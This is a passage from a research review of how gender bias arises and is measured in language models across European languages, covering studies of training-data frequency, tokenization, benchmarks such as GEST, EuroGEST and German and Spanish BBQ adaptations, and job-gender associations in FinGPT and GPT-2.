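The closest equivalent outside English is *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025), which studied models that translate English speech into Spanish, French and Italian. An Italian translation of "I have become a student" has to use either *diventato* (masculine) or *diventata* (feminine). The models were trained on a single public dataset, so the researchers could count how often it contained each form of such words. They then blanked out the audio and recorded which form the models favored without it.

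| | Masculine share in the training text | Average probability of the masculine form without audio |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer model | 68–71% | 74–81% |
| Conformer models | 68–72% | 63–64% |

The ranges cover the three languages. The first design exaggerated the masculine share and the second understated it, although both had nearly the same training counts. The counts seem to roughly determine the masculine share a model predicts, but its design also matters. Blank audio is an unusual input for these models, so the probabilities are approximate.

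Conti and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general prevalence of masculine forms rather than a separate ratio for each word. *Diventato* fits this well, because this masculine form made up only 57 percent of the word's uses in the training text, but the Transformer model gave it a probability of 85 percent without audio. Their other main argument is that 173 of the 197 feminine words in the model's Spanish translations were less common in training than their masculine counterparts. This is less convincing because the model also received the speaker's voice, and a woman's voice can outweigh the counts without making them irrelevant.

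No comparable study seems to exist for a general-purpose language model in a language other than English. LLäMmlein would be the obvious candidate because its corpus is published.

### Rare words and the masculine default

A corpus may contain thousands of sentences about engineers but only three about glassblowers. Three sentences hardly affect the total loss, so the model's probabilities after "glassblower" depend mostly on parameters learned from other words. If most of the people in the corpus are men, the model is likely to predict "he", even if all three glassblowers were women.

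Counts from real text make this argument plausible. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) examines the Pile, a large English training corpus. About 66 percent of its distinct words occur together with "he" at least once, 44 percent with "she" and 42 percent with both. Roughly 24 percent therefore occur with "he" but never with "she", while less than 2 percent occur with "she" but never with "he". The 24 percent figure may be somewhat too high, because the Pile contains some Spanish, where *he* means "I have".

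Conti and Wisniewski (2023), in *Using Artificial French Data to Understand the Emergence of Gender Bias*, tested the effect of rarity. They wrote a simplified French grammar, generated 10,000 sentences from it and trained small models on them, so they could control how often each noun appeared and with which gender. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to determine a noun's gender from the numbers the model computes for it. When nothing in the sentence marked the noun's gender, the probe was right for 73.9 percent of the rarest nouns and 77.3 percent of the most common ones. When an article or adjective showed the gender, it was right about 98 percent of the time, however rare the noun.

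Rare words therefore led to only slightly more errors, and those errors did not consistently favor the majority gender. Conti and Wisniewski varied the share of feminine phrases from 50 percent down to 10 percent and trained twenty models at each level. They then tested the models on nouns whose gender the training text had never revealed. Some models leaned toward the more common gender and others toward the rarer one. The share of feminine phrases made little difference, and even balanced text produced models that leaned toward one gender.

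This is a serious objection to the idea that an imbalance in the corpus automatically creates a masculine default. It may not apply to real text, though, because the artificial sentences had no meaning and their nouns lacked the kind of neighboring words that real nouns have. In a real corpus, "glassblower" appears near words such as "workshop" and "apprentice", which also appear near the names of other crafts that are mostly described as male.

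Once a model has learned an association from real text, the rest of a sentence may not be enough to correct it. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a Dutch version of BERT from scratch and saved it at intervals. From about the twentieth pass through the corpus, a simple dividing line could separate the model's representations of male and female words. In sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"), the representation of the job title often remained on the male side of that line, despite the word "she".

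In the artificial French, by contrast, the context almost always settled the gender. French articles and adjectives often show gender right next to the noun, whereas Dutch *een* is the same for women and men. Many Dutch job titles are also historically masculine forms now used for everyone, so grammar may explain part of Klein and colleagues' result.

### Words split into several tokens

Feminine job titles are often longer than masculine ones, and the tokenizer is more likely to split them. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025), a test of gender stereotypes in 30 European languages, suggests this is one reason models favor masculine forms, but does not test this explanation. The other reason it gives is that masculine forms are more common in training text.

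Splitting a word into several tokens does not necessarily lower the probability a model gives it. The model multiplies the probabilities of the parts, so an additional part makes little difference if it is almost certain to follow. Suppose *Arzt* ("male doctor") is one token and *Ärztin* ("female doctor") consists of *Ärzt* and *in*, and that the feminine word appears in 20 of 100 sentences. A well-trained model gives *Ärzt* a probability of 0.2. If *in* is then practically certain, the whole word also has a probability of about 0.2. The split puts the feminine form at a disadvantage only if the model has learned the second step poorly. If it gives *in* a probability of 0.7, for example, the product falls to 0.14. Models are most likely to learn such steps poorly in rare words, so it is hard to tell the effect of length from the effect of frequency.

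In *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, Iluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effects of word frequency and token count in translation from English into German, Spanish and Hebrew. Native speakers translated 40 job titles into masculine and feminine forms, giving between 45 and 67 pairs per language. The feminine forms had more tokens, although the difference was smaller in Spanish, which often changes only the ending, as in *consejero* and *consejera* ("adviser"). Forms that were frequent in a sample of the training text had fewer tokens, and the model translated them more accurately. Once the researchers took frequency into account, the number of tokens had no significant effect in any of the three languages.

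With so few words, a small effect could have gone unnoticed. But Eluz and colleagues also added the job titles to the vocabulary as whole tokens, so the model no longer split them. Compared with retraining on balanced sentences alone, this only slightly narrowed the gap between masculine and feminine forms in German, where it also lowered translation quality, and it made the bias worse in Hebrew. Frequency is therefore the better-supported explanation, at least for translation.

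### German press quotations about AI

In *Invisible Speakers?*, Belosevic (2026) measured a gender imbalance among quoted speakers and examined how German models respond to it. She extracted direct quotations from November 2025 web articles containing the abbreviation *KI* ("AI"). After she removed irrelevant quotations and those whose speaker's gender was unclear, 2,918 remained. Men accounted for 2,304 of them, or 79 percent.

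Half of the quotations came from company executives, and 85 percent of those were from men. Men also supplied 87 percent of the quotations about information technology. Women supplied a majority only among journalists, with 32 of 50 quotations, and close to half of the quotations about education. Quotations from men and women were about the same length.

Belosevic then trained several programs to label a quotation as a man's or a woman's from its wording alone, after removing names, pronouns and titles that would have identified the speaker. She wanted to see what the programs had learned from their training data, not to build a gender detector. With most clues gone, a tendency to answer "male" would reflect that data.

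Two of the three programs, LLäMmlein with 1 billion parameters and GBERT, a German gap-filling model, had already been pretrained on large German corpora. The third was logistic regression, a simple method that learns a weight for each word and has no pretraining. Belosevic trained the two language models once on 2,044 quotations with the natural surplus of men and once on 796 quotations, half of them from women. She trained the logistic regression only on the balanced set. The test set contained 86 quotations from women and 85 from men.

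| Program | Training quotations | Women labeled as men | Men labeled as women | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBERT | skewed | 83 of 86 (97%) | 4 of 85 (5%) | 49% |
| LLäMmlein 1B | skewed | 72 of 86 (84%) | 5 of 85 (6%) | 55% |
| GBERT | balanced | 57 of 86 (66%) | 18 of 85 (21%) | 56% |
| LLäMmlein 1B | balanced | 41 of 86 (48%) | 33 of 85 (39%) | 57% |
| Logistic regression | balanced | 37 of 86 (43%) | 36 of 85 (42%) | 57% |

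After training on the skewed quotations, both language models labeled almost everyone as male. GBERT was about 81 percent correct during development, but a program that always answered "male" would have done about as well, because the quotations used to check it were also mostly from men. Belosevic warns that researchers who use such a model to record who speaks in the press would miss most of the women.

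Balanced training reduced the problem considerably, but GBERT still mislabeled three times as many women as men, while the logistic regression showed no such difference. Belosevic therefore concludes that the male default comes partly from pretraining, though her results support this less strongly than they seem to.

The skew in the training data could explain the results by itself, without any effect from pretraining. With about four quotations from men for every one from a woman, "female" is the likelier label only if the wording is more than about four times as typical of women as of men, and few remarks about AI are worded that distinctively. A program that outputs the likeliest label will therefore answer "male" nearly every time, just as it would label all the engineers male when 80 percent of them are. A logistic regression trained on the skewed quotations might have done the same,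 but Belosevic did not include one.

The balanced results are harder to interpret because none of the three models clearly did better than chance. Someone labeling the 171 test quotations by coin toss would get between 73 and 98 right about 95 percent of the time. The logistic regression got 98 right, LLäMmlein 97 and GBERT 96. These low scores are not surprising, since *SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) found that language models need large amounts of pretraining text to pick up traits such as gender and age. But a simple classifier that learns almost nothing from balanced data will make about as many errors in one direction as in the other, so its even errors are poor evidence that a lack of pretraining made it neutral.

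The same coin can test for a male default, because it would also label between 73 and 98 quotations as male. LLäMmlein applied the male label 93 times after balanced training, so it shows no clear default. Belosevic's analysis also found that LLäMmlein's remaining gap could be zero. GBERT applied the label 124 times, far too many to be explained by the small test set.

GBERT's tendency is real, but it may not come from the German text it was pretrained on. When a program can barely tell the two groups apart, most of its scores lie close to the dividing line, so a slight shift in one direction changes many labels. Chance events in training, such as the order of the examples, could cause such a shift. Belosevic reports a single result for each model and training set, whereas Conti and Wisniewski trained twenty models at each level and found leanings in both directions even with balanced data.

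The two language models also differed in how they were trained after pretraining. With balanced data, LLäMmlein went through about 600 rounds of parameter updates. GBERT went through about 150, at a tenth of LLäMmlein's learning rate, so it may have had less opportunity to adapt to the new examples. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that English models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how strongly they link gender to other traits, and they advise developers to watch for seemingly harmless differences in configuration.

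A stronger test would be to train GBERT many times on the balanced quotations and compare it with a model of the same design that starts from random parameters. If only the pretrained version kept labeling women as men, pretraining would be the likely cause.

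## Measuring gender bias in languages with grammatical gender

Researchers need a way to score stereotyping bias so they can compare models or check whether a remedy works. Most tests were designed for English. They typically swap one gendered word in a sentence and measure how the model's probabilities change. This method often fails in languages that mark gender differently.

### Why English tests fail in other languages

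Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, ran the same test on an English and a German version of BERT, the gap-filling model. In a sentence such as "My mother is a firefighter", they hid the word "mother" and recorded the probability the model gave it. They then hid the job title as well and recorded the probability again. The score is

association = ln(p / p₀)

where p is the probability of "mother" when the job title is visible and p₀ its probability when the title is hidden. If the word "firefighter" lowers the probability from 2 percent to 1 percent, the score is ln 0.5, or −0.69. A positive score means that the job title makes the word for the person more likely.

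The test combined 18 words for people with 60 jobs the researchers chose from U.S. labor statistics. Twenty of the jobs are held mostly by women, twenty mostly by men, and twenty by about as many women as men.

| Jobs | English, women | English, men | German, women | German, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly female | 0.50 | −0.68 | 2.05 | 1.34 |
| Balanced | −0.35 | 0.05 | 2.14 | 1.36 |
| Mostly male | −0.83 | 0.16 | 2.14 | 1.46 |

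The English scores follow the gender split in the labor market, except that words for women also score below zero in the balanced jobs. The German scores are nearly the same in all three rows, as if the model associated women as strongly with car repair as with nursing.

This happens because German job titles mark gender. A sentence about a mother has to use *Feuerwehrfrau* ("firewoman"), and one about a father *Feuerwehrmann* ("fireman"). When the title is visible, the model can infer the hidden person's gender from the grammar, regardless of what it has learned about the job. Words for women probably score higher because an ending such as *-in* clearly marks a woman, while masculine titles can also refer to people in general. Bartl and colleagues concluded that their method works for English but not for German. Klein and colleagues expect similar complications in Dutch, which marks gender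 on some words.

Other English tests compare a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the gender they express, such as "Women talk a lot" and "Men talk a lot". Gamboa and colleagues describe two problems that can arise when translating such pairs. In French, the obvious versions, *Les femmes sont bavardes* and *Les hommes sont bavards*, differ in half of their words, so the French team used *parlent à tort et à travers* (roughly, "talk all over the place"), which is the same for both genders. In Finnish, "He was timid" and "She was timid" both become *Hän oli arka*, which leaves nothing to compare. Researchers have replaced such pronouns with names or with words like "man" and "woman", or dropped the sentences.

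### GEST and EuroGEST

*Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (Pikuliak, Hrckova and colleagues, 2023) measures gender bias through the grammatical gender a model favors. Its test, GEST, consists of first-person English sentences such as "I am emotional". The English does not show the speaker's gender, but a Slovak translator has to choose between *Som emotívny* (a man speaking) and *Som emotívna* (a woman speaking). A model that gives the feminine version a relatively high probability associates being emotional with women. Because the sentence is about a single speaker, the masculine form cannot refer to a mixed group.

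The team interviewed five gender experts, collected more than 100 stereotypes from the literature and merged them into 16, seven about women and nine about men. Five professional translators then each wrote about 50 sentences per stereotype, 4,002 in total. Team members judged whether each sentence sounded typically male or female before they learned which stereotype it was meant to express. They kept 3,565 sentences, which work in English and nine Slavic languages.

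In English, the researchers show the speaker's gender by adding *he said* or *she said* to a sentence such as "I am emotional." The same approach works for any sentence that is gender-neutral in its own language. Finnish needs "the man said" and "the woman said", because *hän* means both "he" and "she" and would make the two versions identical.

Rowe and colleagues extended GEST to 30 European languages. For each of the 20 languages that mark gender on nouns, adjectives or verbs, they had Google Translate translate every sentence twice, once after "The man said" and once after "The woman said". They removed the frame and compared the results:

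- If the two translations were identical, the sentence counted as neutral. An Italian example is *Ho fondato la mia azienda quando avevo 18 anni* ("I started my own company when I was 18").
- If they differed by no more than two letters in a single word, they counted as a gendered pair, as with *Mi sono arreso* and *Mi sono arresa* ("I gave up").
- If they differed by more, the researchers discarded them.

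The result, EuroGEST, has 14,538 gendered pairs and 56,497 neutral sentences, about 71,000 items in total. The rule would discard the Spanish pair *Soy un buen jefe* and *Soy una buena jefa* ("I am a good boss") because three words change. Slavic languages lost the most sentences at this step, probably because they often mark gender on several words. The test therefore leaves out many of the sentences in which gender is most visible.

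Professional translators checked 100 sentences in each of the 29 languages other than English. They rated the quality of the translations at 90.8 out of 100 on average. They agreed with 95.9 percent of the labels (masculine, feminine or neutral), and with 94.5 percent in the languages with gendered pairs, where labeling is harder. The labels are better supported than the quality ratings. In 15 languages, two translators rated the same sentences. They disagreed on 3 percent of the labels, but their quality ratings had a correlation of only 0.37. The Maltese translations were consistently worse than the others.

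Some of the remaining errors involve gender. In a sentence about asking an artist on a date, Google Translate tends to make the artist a woman when the speaker is a man, and a man when the speaker is a woman. The two versions then differ in the artist's gender rather than the speaker's.

*Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) criticizes EuroGEST for treating grammatical gender as if it were the gender of a person. This is a serious problem for tests that include words such as *mesa* ("table"), but it matters less for EuroGEST because the ending in most of its gendered pairs marks the speaker's gender.

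### From probabilities to a stereotype score

The test starts from the log-likelihood of each sentence, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to it. Rowe and colleagues divide this by the number of tokens, T, so that long sentences do not automatically score lower:

ℓ(S) = (1/T) · Σ ln p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

They then convert the difference between the masculine and the feminine version into a number between 0 and 1:

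r = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ(masculine) − ℓ(feminine)))

A value of 0.5 means no preference, and a higher value means a preference for the masculine version. The paper prints the subtraction in the reverse order, but only this order matches its description of r as the relative likelihood of the masculine version.

Suppose a model splits the Slovak pair into three tokens and gives them these invented probabilities:

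| Token | Masculine version | Feminine version |
|---|---|---|
| Som | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| emotív | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ny / na | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Average log-likelihood | −2.70 | −2.93 |

The averages differ by 0.23, so r is about 0.56. The model gives the masculine ending twice the probability of the feminine one, but r makes the preference look slight because averaging spreads the difference over three tokens. In a sentence with twelve tokens, the same two-to-one preference would give an r of only 0.51.

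Averaging the log-probability per token can reverse the result if the two versions have different numbers of tokens. Suppose the masculine version has three tokens and a probability of 1 in 1,000, while the feminine version has four tokens and a probability of 1 in 2,000. The averages are −2.30 and −1.90, which gives an r of 0.40. The test would record a preference for the feminine version, although the masculine one is twice as likely.

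A single value of r therefore says little, and the researchers only compare stereotypes with one another. The average of r over all sentences for one stereotype is its masculine rate, q. The overall stereotype rate is

g = q(male stereotypes) / q(female stereotypes)

where each q is the average over the stereotypes in that group. If the male stereotypes average 0.54 and the female ones 0.48, g is 0.54/0.48, or about 1.13. A value above 1 means that the model prefers masculine forms more strongly in sentences like "I am a born leader" than in sentences like "I am emotional". Any effect of sentence length or tokenization that is the same for both groups largely cancels out.

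The masculine default does not cancel completely in g. If a language has a stronger default, the two averages might be 0.74 and 0.68. The gap is still 0.06, but g falls to 1.09. Small differences in g between languages may therefore come from the default rather than the stereotypes. Rowe and colleagues also report how far each stereotype is from an estimated default for the language, which avoids this problem.

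The original GEST score uses only the probabilities of the two gendered words. For a model that writes from left to right, scoring the whole sentence has an advantage because it includes the words that come after the gendered one. In *Mi sono arresa facilmente, senza combattere* ("I gave up easily, without a fight"), the gendered ending is on *arresa* ("gave up"), so a score for the ending alone would miss whatever "easily" and "without a fight" add to the stereotype.

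### How the sixteen stereotypes rank

Rowe and colleagues tested 24 models. They ranked the stereotypes in detail for three of them, EuroLLM 9B, Salamandra 7B and Teuken 7B, in the 24 official languages of the European Union. All three are small, instruction-tuned models built for European languages. Thirteen of the 16 stereotypes appeared consistently:

| | Strongest | Also present | Neutral or reversed in most languages |
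|---|---|---|---|
| Women are | beautiful; empathetic and caring; neat and diligent | emotional and irrational; gentle, kind and submissive; social | weak |
| Men are | leaders; strong; tough and rough; professional | self-confident; rational; childish | providers; sexual |

Some exceptions appeared in individual languages. In Slovenian, all three models clearly associated weakness with women, and in Czech, all three associated childishness more with women than with men. Other exceptions appeared in only one model. In Polish, for example, being emotional was the stereotype most strongly associated with women in Salamandra, but not in the other two models. Larger models generally had higher stereotype rates, and instruction tuning did not reliably lower them.

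The ranking resembles earlier results from GEST. Pikuliak and colleagues had four translation systems translate the English sentences into Slavic languages, and beauty was the most feminine stereotype in 31 of 32 combinations of system and language. "Men are sexual" was also on the feminine side. Pikuliak and colleagues suggest that texts often describe women as objects of desire, and that these descriptions outweigh the stereotype about men.

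The topic of a sentence may matter as much as its meaning. Pikuliak and colleagues picked out 166 sentences that express male stereotypes but contain words such as "children" or "family". In English models that write text, the ratio of masculine to feminine probability averaged 1.16 for male stereotypes and 0.96 for both female stereotypes and the 166 family sentences. This may be why "men are providers" came out neutral, since sentences about supporting a family contain such words. Negation causes a similar problem. "I did not let my emotions take over" expresses a male stereotype, but a model may respond mainly to the word "emotions".

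### Question-answering tests

In another type of test, a model answers questions about a short scene. Most of these tests adapt BBQ, an English test written for the United States. *GG-BBQ* (Satheesh, Klug and colleagues, 2025) translates BBQ's questions about gender into German. In one scene, a board meeting starts late because a man and a woman did not arrive on time. The model has to answer who assisted the board. The scene does not include this information, so the correct answer is "unknown". A second version adds that the woman was to lead the meeting and the man was to take the minutes, which makes "the man" correct.

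For the unclear version, the bias score is

bias = (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) / all answers

If a model answers "unknown" to 60 of 100 such questions, gives the stereotyped answer to 30 and contradicts the stereotype on 10, its score is 0.20. For the clear version, the score is the model's accuracy when the correct answer fits the stereotype minus its accuracy when the correct answer contradicts it. An unbiased model would score zero on both versions and answer every question correctly.

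Translating the questions caused a problem similar to the one Bartl and colleagues had with job titles. The translation program always turned the question about the board meeting, "Who is the secretary?", into *Wer ist die Sekretärin?*, which uses the feminine form. A model could pick the woman from the grammar alone, so a language expert rewrote the question as *Wer assistierte dem Vorstand?* ("Who assisted the board?"). The English word "friend" needed two German versions, *Freund* and *Freundin*. Fifty English templates became 167 German ones, and the corrections took more than 15 hours.

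The researchers tested ten models, once with words such as *Mann* ("man") and *Frau* ("woman") and once with first names. The table shows the bias scores on unclear questions for the five models without instruction tuning. The last one is not a small model and is included for comparison.

| Model | Parameters | With "man" and "woman" | With first names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.26 | −0.81 |
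| Mistral v0.3 | 7 billion | 0.15 | −0.20 |
| Llama3-German | 8 billion | 0.19 | −0.59 |
| leo-hessianai | 13 billion | 0.08 | −0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.39 | −0.72 |

All ten models favored the stereotype with general words and contradicted it with names. Satheesh and colleagues could not explain the reversal. The scores on clear questions suggest that the name version does not measure stereotypes well. On the clear questions with names, Llama 3.2 scored −0.95 and answered 51 percent correctly. If the answers to half of these questions contradict a stereotype and the other half fit one, the model was right about 98 percent of the time on the first half and only about 4 percent on the second. Some other pattern in the questions, such as the order of the names, seems a more likely cause than such a strong counter-stereotype learned from ordinary text.

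Ruiz-Fernández, Mina and colleagues (2025), in *EsBBQ and CaBBQ*, adapted BBQ to Spanish and Catalan more thoroughly. They asked people in Spain which negative stereotypes they had heard or experienced, and used the 705 answers to revise the test. Of the original templates, 28 of the 29 on gender identity described stereotypes that also exist in Spain about the same groups, compared with 6 of the 25 on nationality. The team also wrote 110 new templates across all topics, and the finished gender category has 66 templates.

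Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues tested only small models, including Salamandra and FLOR, the family that Aitana was built from. All of them leaned toward stereotypes on average, but this average covers ten topics, including age, religion and physical appearance, so it is not a measure of gender bias. They also warn that a low score does not mean that a model is unbiased. The smallest models often answered wrongly even when the text contained the answer, and a model that picks answers almost at random will get a low score because it chooses stereotypes about as often as their opposites.

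*MBBQ* (2024), which uses the same questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish, addresses this problem with a separate set of control questions. The researchers excluded two models from the bias analysis because those models scored barely above chance on the controls.

Basque also has a BBQ adaptation, which covers eight topics according to *PBBQ* (2025). It contains hand-adapted versions of the original questions and no new ones. Basque is almost genderless, so its grammar rarely reveals the answer the way German job titles do. A few Basque job titles do differ by gender. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) gives the example of *andereño* for a female schoolteacher and *maisu* for a male one.

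### Counting people and words in generated text

A more direct method is to let the model write and then examine the text. Researchers can count how many characters are women, which measures representation bias, or compare the words that appear in texts about women and men, which measures stereotyping bias. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) does the second for German with the score

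bias(w) = ln(P(w | woman) / P(w | man))

where P(w | woman) is the share of the word w among all words in texts about women. If "family" makes up 0.3 percent of the words in texts about women and 0.1 percent in texts about men, its score is ln 3, or about 1.1. Before counting, the researchers removed gendered endings from nouns. Otherwise *Lehrerin* ("female teacher") would appear only in texts about women, and the score would again reflect grammar.

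Counting people in generated texts measures what users read, but it needs many texts, and the sampling settings can affect the results. Masculine plurals and epicene words also make it hard to count people by gender, as they did in Derner and colleagues' counts of Spanish training text. Probability tests take less computation and are more repeatable, although a repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) found that log-likelihood scores were more stable than scores from generated answers, which varied with small changes in the request.

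### Whether the scores predict behavior

Much of the research on this question compares bias scores calculated from a model's internals, such as its word vectors or probabilities, with bias in a practical task. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found that the two did not correlate for word vectors in English and Spanish. *Debiasing isn't enough!* (2022) compared 28 gap-filling models and found weak and inconsistent correlations, even after further training for the task. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) had mixed results with five models. Some internal scores correlated strongly with bias in a task that uses short biographies, but scores from CrowS-Pairs, a widely used test with sentence pairs, correlated less strongly.

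Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the 2020 comparison with the same words in both measurements. It found a moderate to high correlation for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but still little or none for detecting hate speech. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), an internal score that had correlated strongly with bias in a task no longer did so when the researchers computed it on different test sentences (r² = 0.025). It would therefore be risky to use a score based on sentences about being emotional to predict how a model will rank job applications.

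In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared artificial tests of gender bias with tasks closer to everyday use. They gave seven English instruction-tuned models three artificial tests, including one that compares the probabilities of male and female words after a phrase such as "accountant is". They then had the models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for language learners. The artificial tests were no better than chance at identifying the model that was least biased in the writing tasks, though a study of only seven models could have missed a modest relation. Bias in one writing task was also only weakly related to bias in the others, so a model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still write unbalanced exercises.

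*Guilt by Association* (2026) found that in four models without instruction tuning, the probabilities of the first word leaned the same way as the generated text. Instruction-tuned models gave the tested words almost no probability at that position, probably because most of it went to chat formatting. Tests of this kind may therefore measure bias less well in a finished chat assistant than in the base model it was built from.

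A related problem is that the part of a model where researchers can most easily detect a stereotype is not necessarily the part that most affects its answers. Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, studied three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, which process text in a series of steps called layers. A simple classifier could best tell stereotyped answers from correct ones in the middle layers, but the last layer had the strongest estimated effect on the model's answer.

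Pikuliak and colleagues compared their GEST score with WinoBias, an English test about pronouns and jobs, and found a correlation of 0.95 across 11 gap-filling models. This is good evidence that the score reflects more than the particular sentences in GEST, but weaker evidence about how models behave, because they also computed the WinoBias score from the probabilities of "he" and "she". They point out that two models with unusual training text, one trained only on Wikipedia and the other on text about programming, had low scores for their size, as expected if GEST detects stereotypes that models learn from ordinary text.

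Rowe and colleagues accept that scores like EuroGEST's do not predict whether a model will discriminate in a particular use, and recommend them for finding strong biases that deserve a closer look. They also argue that practical tests are hard to extend to many languages. This is a reasonable defense of EuroGEST as a first check, but a developer who wants to know whether a Slovak model writes balanced schoolbooks still has to have it write sample passages and check them for bias.

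### Local stereotypes and other genders

A translated test can only detect the stereotypes its authors included. Gamboa and colleagues describe workshops in which women in rural India supplied sentences about gender. The participants associated men with curiosity and women with reservedness, neither of which is on GEST's list. Yet about half of the 124 tests in the survey involved local people but had no record of which cultural problems the tests addressed, and another tenth did not account for culture at all.

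Local validation may also change the results. In *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a test for Bangladesh, four models were more biased on the questions that local annotators had validated. If this holds elsewhere, tests with unsuitable stereotypes will make models look fairer than they are. The wording of the request changed the size of these models' bias but not its direction.

Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that EuroGEST may miss regional stereotypes and reflect English-speaking norms. The influence of English-speaking norms seems a smaller concern than for translations of BBQ, because a Slovak team created GEST's list using European research on gender. Rowe and colleagues defend machine translation as a temporary solution, since having native speakers write tests for 30 languages would take far more work. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) describes an alternative that collects test material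 separately in each language.

Most tests also cover only two genders. Gamboa and colleagues found that 68 percent of the studies they reviewed used only male and female categories, while 17 percent included non-binary people. Pikuliak and colleagues say they use two genders because their method depends on grammatical gender and many languages have no established non-binary forms. Rowe and colleagues give the same reason, but they have begun consulting language experts about suitable forms for a later version of their test.

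Question-answering tests are less constrained by grammatical gender because they can name a group without inflecting a word for it. The German test includes non-binary people, and its sentences are reworded to avoid pronouns. The Spanish and Catalan tests cover non-binary people in a separate category that also includes sexual orientation.

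## Jobs, names and traits in generated text

Probability scores don't reliably predict what a model writes, so several research groups have examined the generated text itself. They prompt a model to name or describe a person with a certain job or interest, then check whether that person is a woman or a man. Some also compare the results with employment statistics. Most of these studies include large models, which this report uses mainly for comparison.

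### First names after Finnish job titles

In 2023, Luukkonen and colleagues, who developed FinGPT, gave it the Finnish version of "The name of the [job holder] was" and checked whether it supplied a woman's or a man's name. Finnish job titles rarely show gender, so the prompt seldom indicated one. The researchers report results only for the largest of the seven models, which has 13 billion parameters.

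They counted a name as male or female if national statistics linked it to that gender in 95 percent of cases. This left roughly 120 to 520 names per job. They then compared the share of women's names for each job with the share of women working in it, using figures published in 2020 by Statistics Finland, the national statistics office. The table shows ten of the 44 jobs.

| Job | Women among workers | Women among FinGPT's names | Result |
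|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurse | 91% | 96% | close to the statistics |
| Software engineer | 19% | 14% | close to the statistics |
| Bus driver | 11% | 9% | close to the statistics |
| Practical nurse | 89% | 100% | exaggerated |
| Study advisor | 71% | 99% | exaggerated |
| House builder | 6% | 0.6% | exaggerated |
| Seller | 65% | 22% | shifted toward men |
| Office cleaner | 83% | 32% | shifted toward men |
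| Bank worker | 78% | 16% | shifted toward men |
| Physician | 61% | 15% | shifted toward men |

All 370 names that FinGPT generated for practical nurses were women's names, compared with only 3 of the 505 for house builders. In these jobs, FinGPT exaggerated an imbalance that exists in Finland. Most sellers, cleaners, bank workers and physicians there are women, but FinGPT gave people in these jobs mostly men's names.

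Luukkonen and colleagues conclude that the model "broadly reflects the actual labor distribution". Jobs with more women did generally receive more women's names, with a correlation of about 0.79 between the actual and predicted shares across all 44 jobs. But the model underrepresented women overall. In the average job, women make up 52 percent of the workers but only 38 percent of the names, and their share was lower among the names than among the workers in 33 of the 44 jobs. Women are the majority in 24 of these jobs, and FinGPT gave ten of those a male majority. Only one job, real estate agent, changed from a male majority to a female one.

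Some of the shift may come from the job titles. The Finnish title for a store manager, *myymäläesimies*, contains the word *mies* ("man"), and its share of women fell from 63 to 14 percent. The share for *yleissihteeri* fell from 87 to 22 percent. The developers translate this word as "secretary", but it often means the secretary-general of an organization. The share for *toimistosihteeri* ("office secretary") fell much less, from 97 to 70 percent. The titles for physicians and bank workers, however, contain no such clue.

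The training text is another likely cause. FinGPT's corpus includes old novels and news archives going back to 1992, while the employment figures are recent, so the text may describe a time when more physicians were men. The developers attribute the bias to the corpus, but they did not report how often men's and women's names appear with these job titles in it. Sampling settings that favor likely words could help explain why practical nurses reached 100 percent, but not readily why a mostly female job became mostly male.

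### Less segregation in GPT-2

*Bias Out-of-the-Box* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of English, had a more reassuring result. It tested the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, which was then the most downloaded text-generating model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The researchers had it complete phrases such as "The woman works as a" and "The man works as a" 7,000 times each. They then matched 44 of the model's 50 most frequent job titles to American employment statistics.

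GPT-2 separated women and men less than the American labor market did. In jobs where fewer than a quarter of workers are women, its share of women was 8.7 percentage points too high on average. In jobs where more than three quarters are women, it was 6.5 points too low. The same calculation for the Finnish results looks quite different:

| Women among actual workers | GPT-2, English | FinGPT 13B, Finnish |
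|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | +8.7 points | −3.8 points |
| Above 75% | −6.5 points | −14.8 points |

GPT-2 moved both groups of jobs toward an even split, while FinGPT moved both toward men. This does not show that Finnish models are more biased, because Kirk and colleagues' prompts stated the person's gender and left the job open, whereas the Finnish prompt stated the job and left the gender open. Kirk and colleagues also used equal numbers of prompts for women and men and then scaled the results to match the American workforce. A general preference for male characters could therefore appear in the Finnish results but not in theirs.

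Random errors may also explain part of GPT-2's apparent fairness. If 3 percent of the workers in a job are women, a model can underestimate their share by at most 3 points but can overestimate it by far more. Errors therefore tend to raise women's estimated share in mostly male jobs and lower it in mostly female ones. Kirk and colleagues suggest instead that people may write more often about exceptions, such as male nurses.

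By another measure, GPT-2 was more stereotyped than the labor market. Its five most common jobs for women, which were waitress, nurse, maid, receptionist and teacher, made up 41 percent of the jobs it gave women. In the United States, the five largest occupations employ 17 percent of women. For men, the top five made up 24 percent of GPT-2's answers and 14 percent of US employment. Half of GPT-2's answers for women came from eight jobs, compared with sixteen for men.

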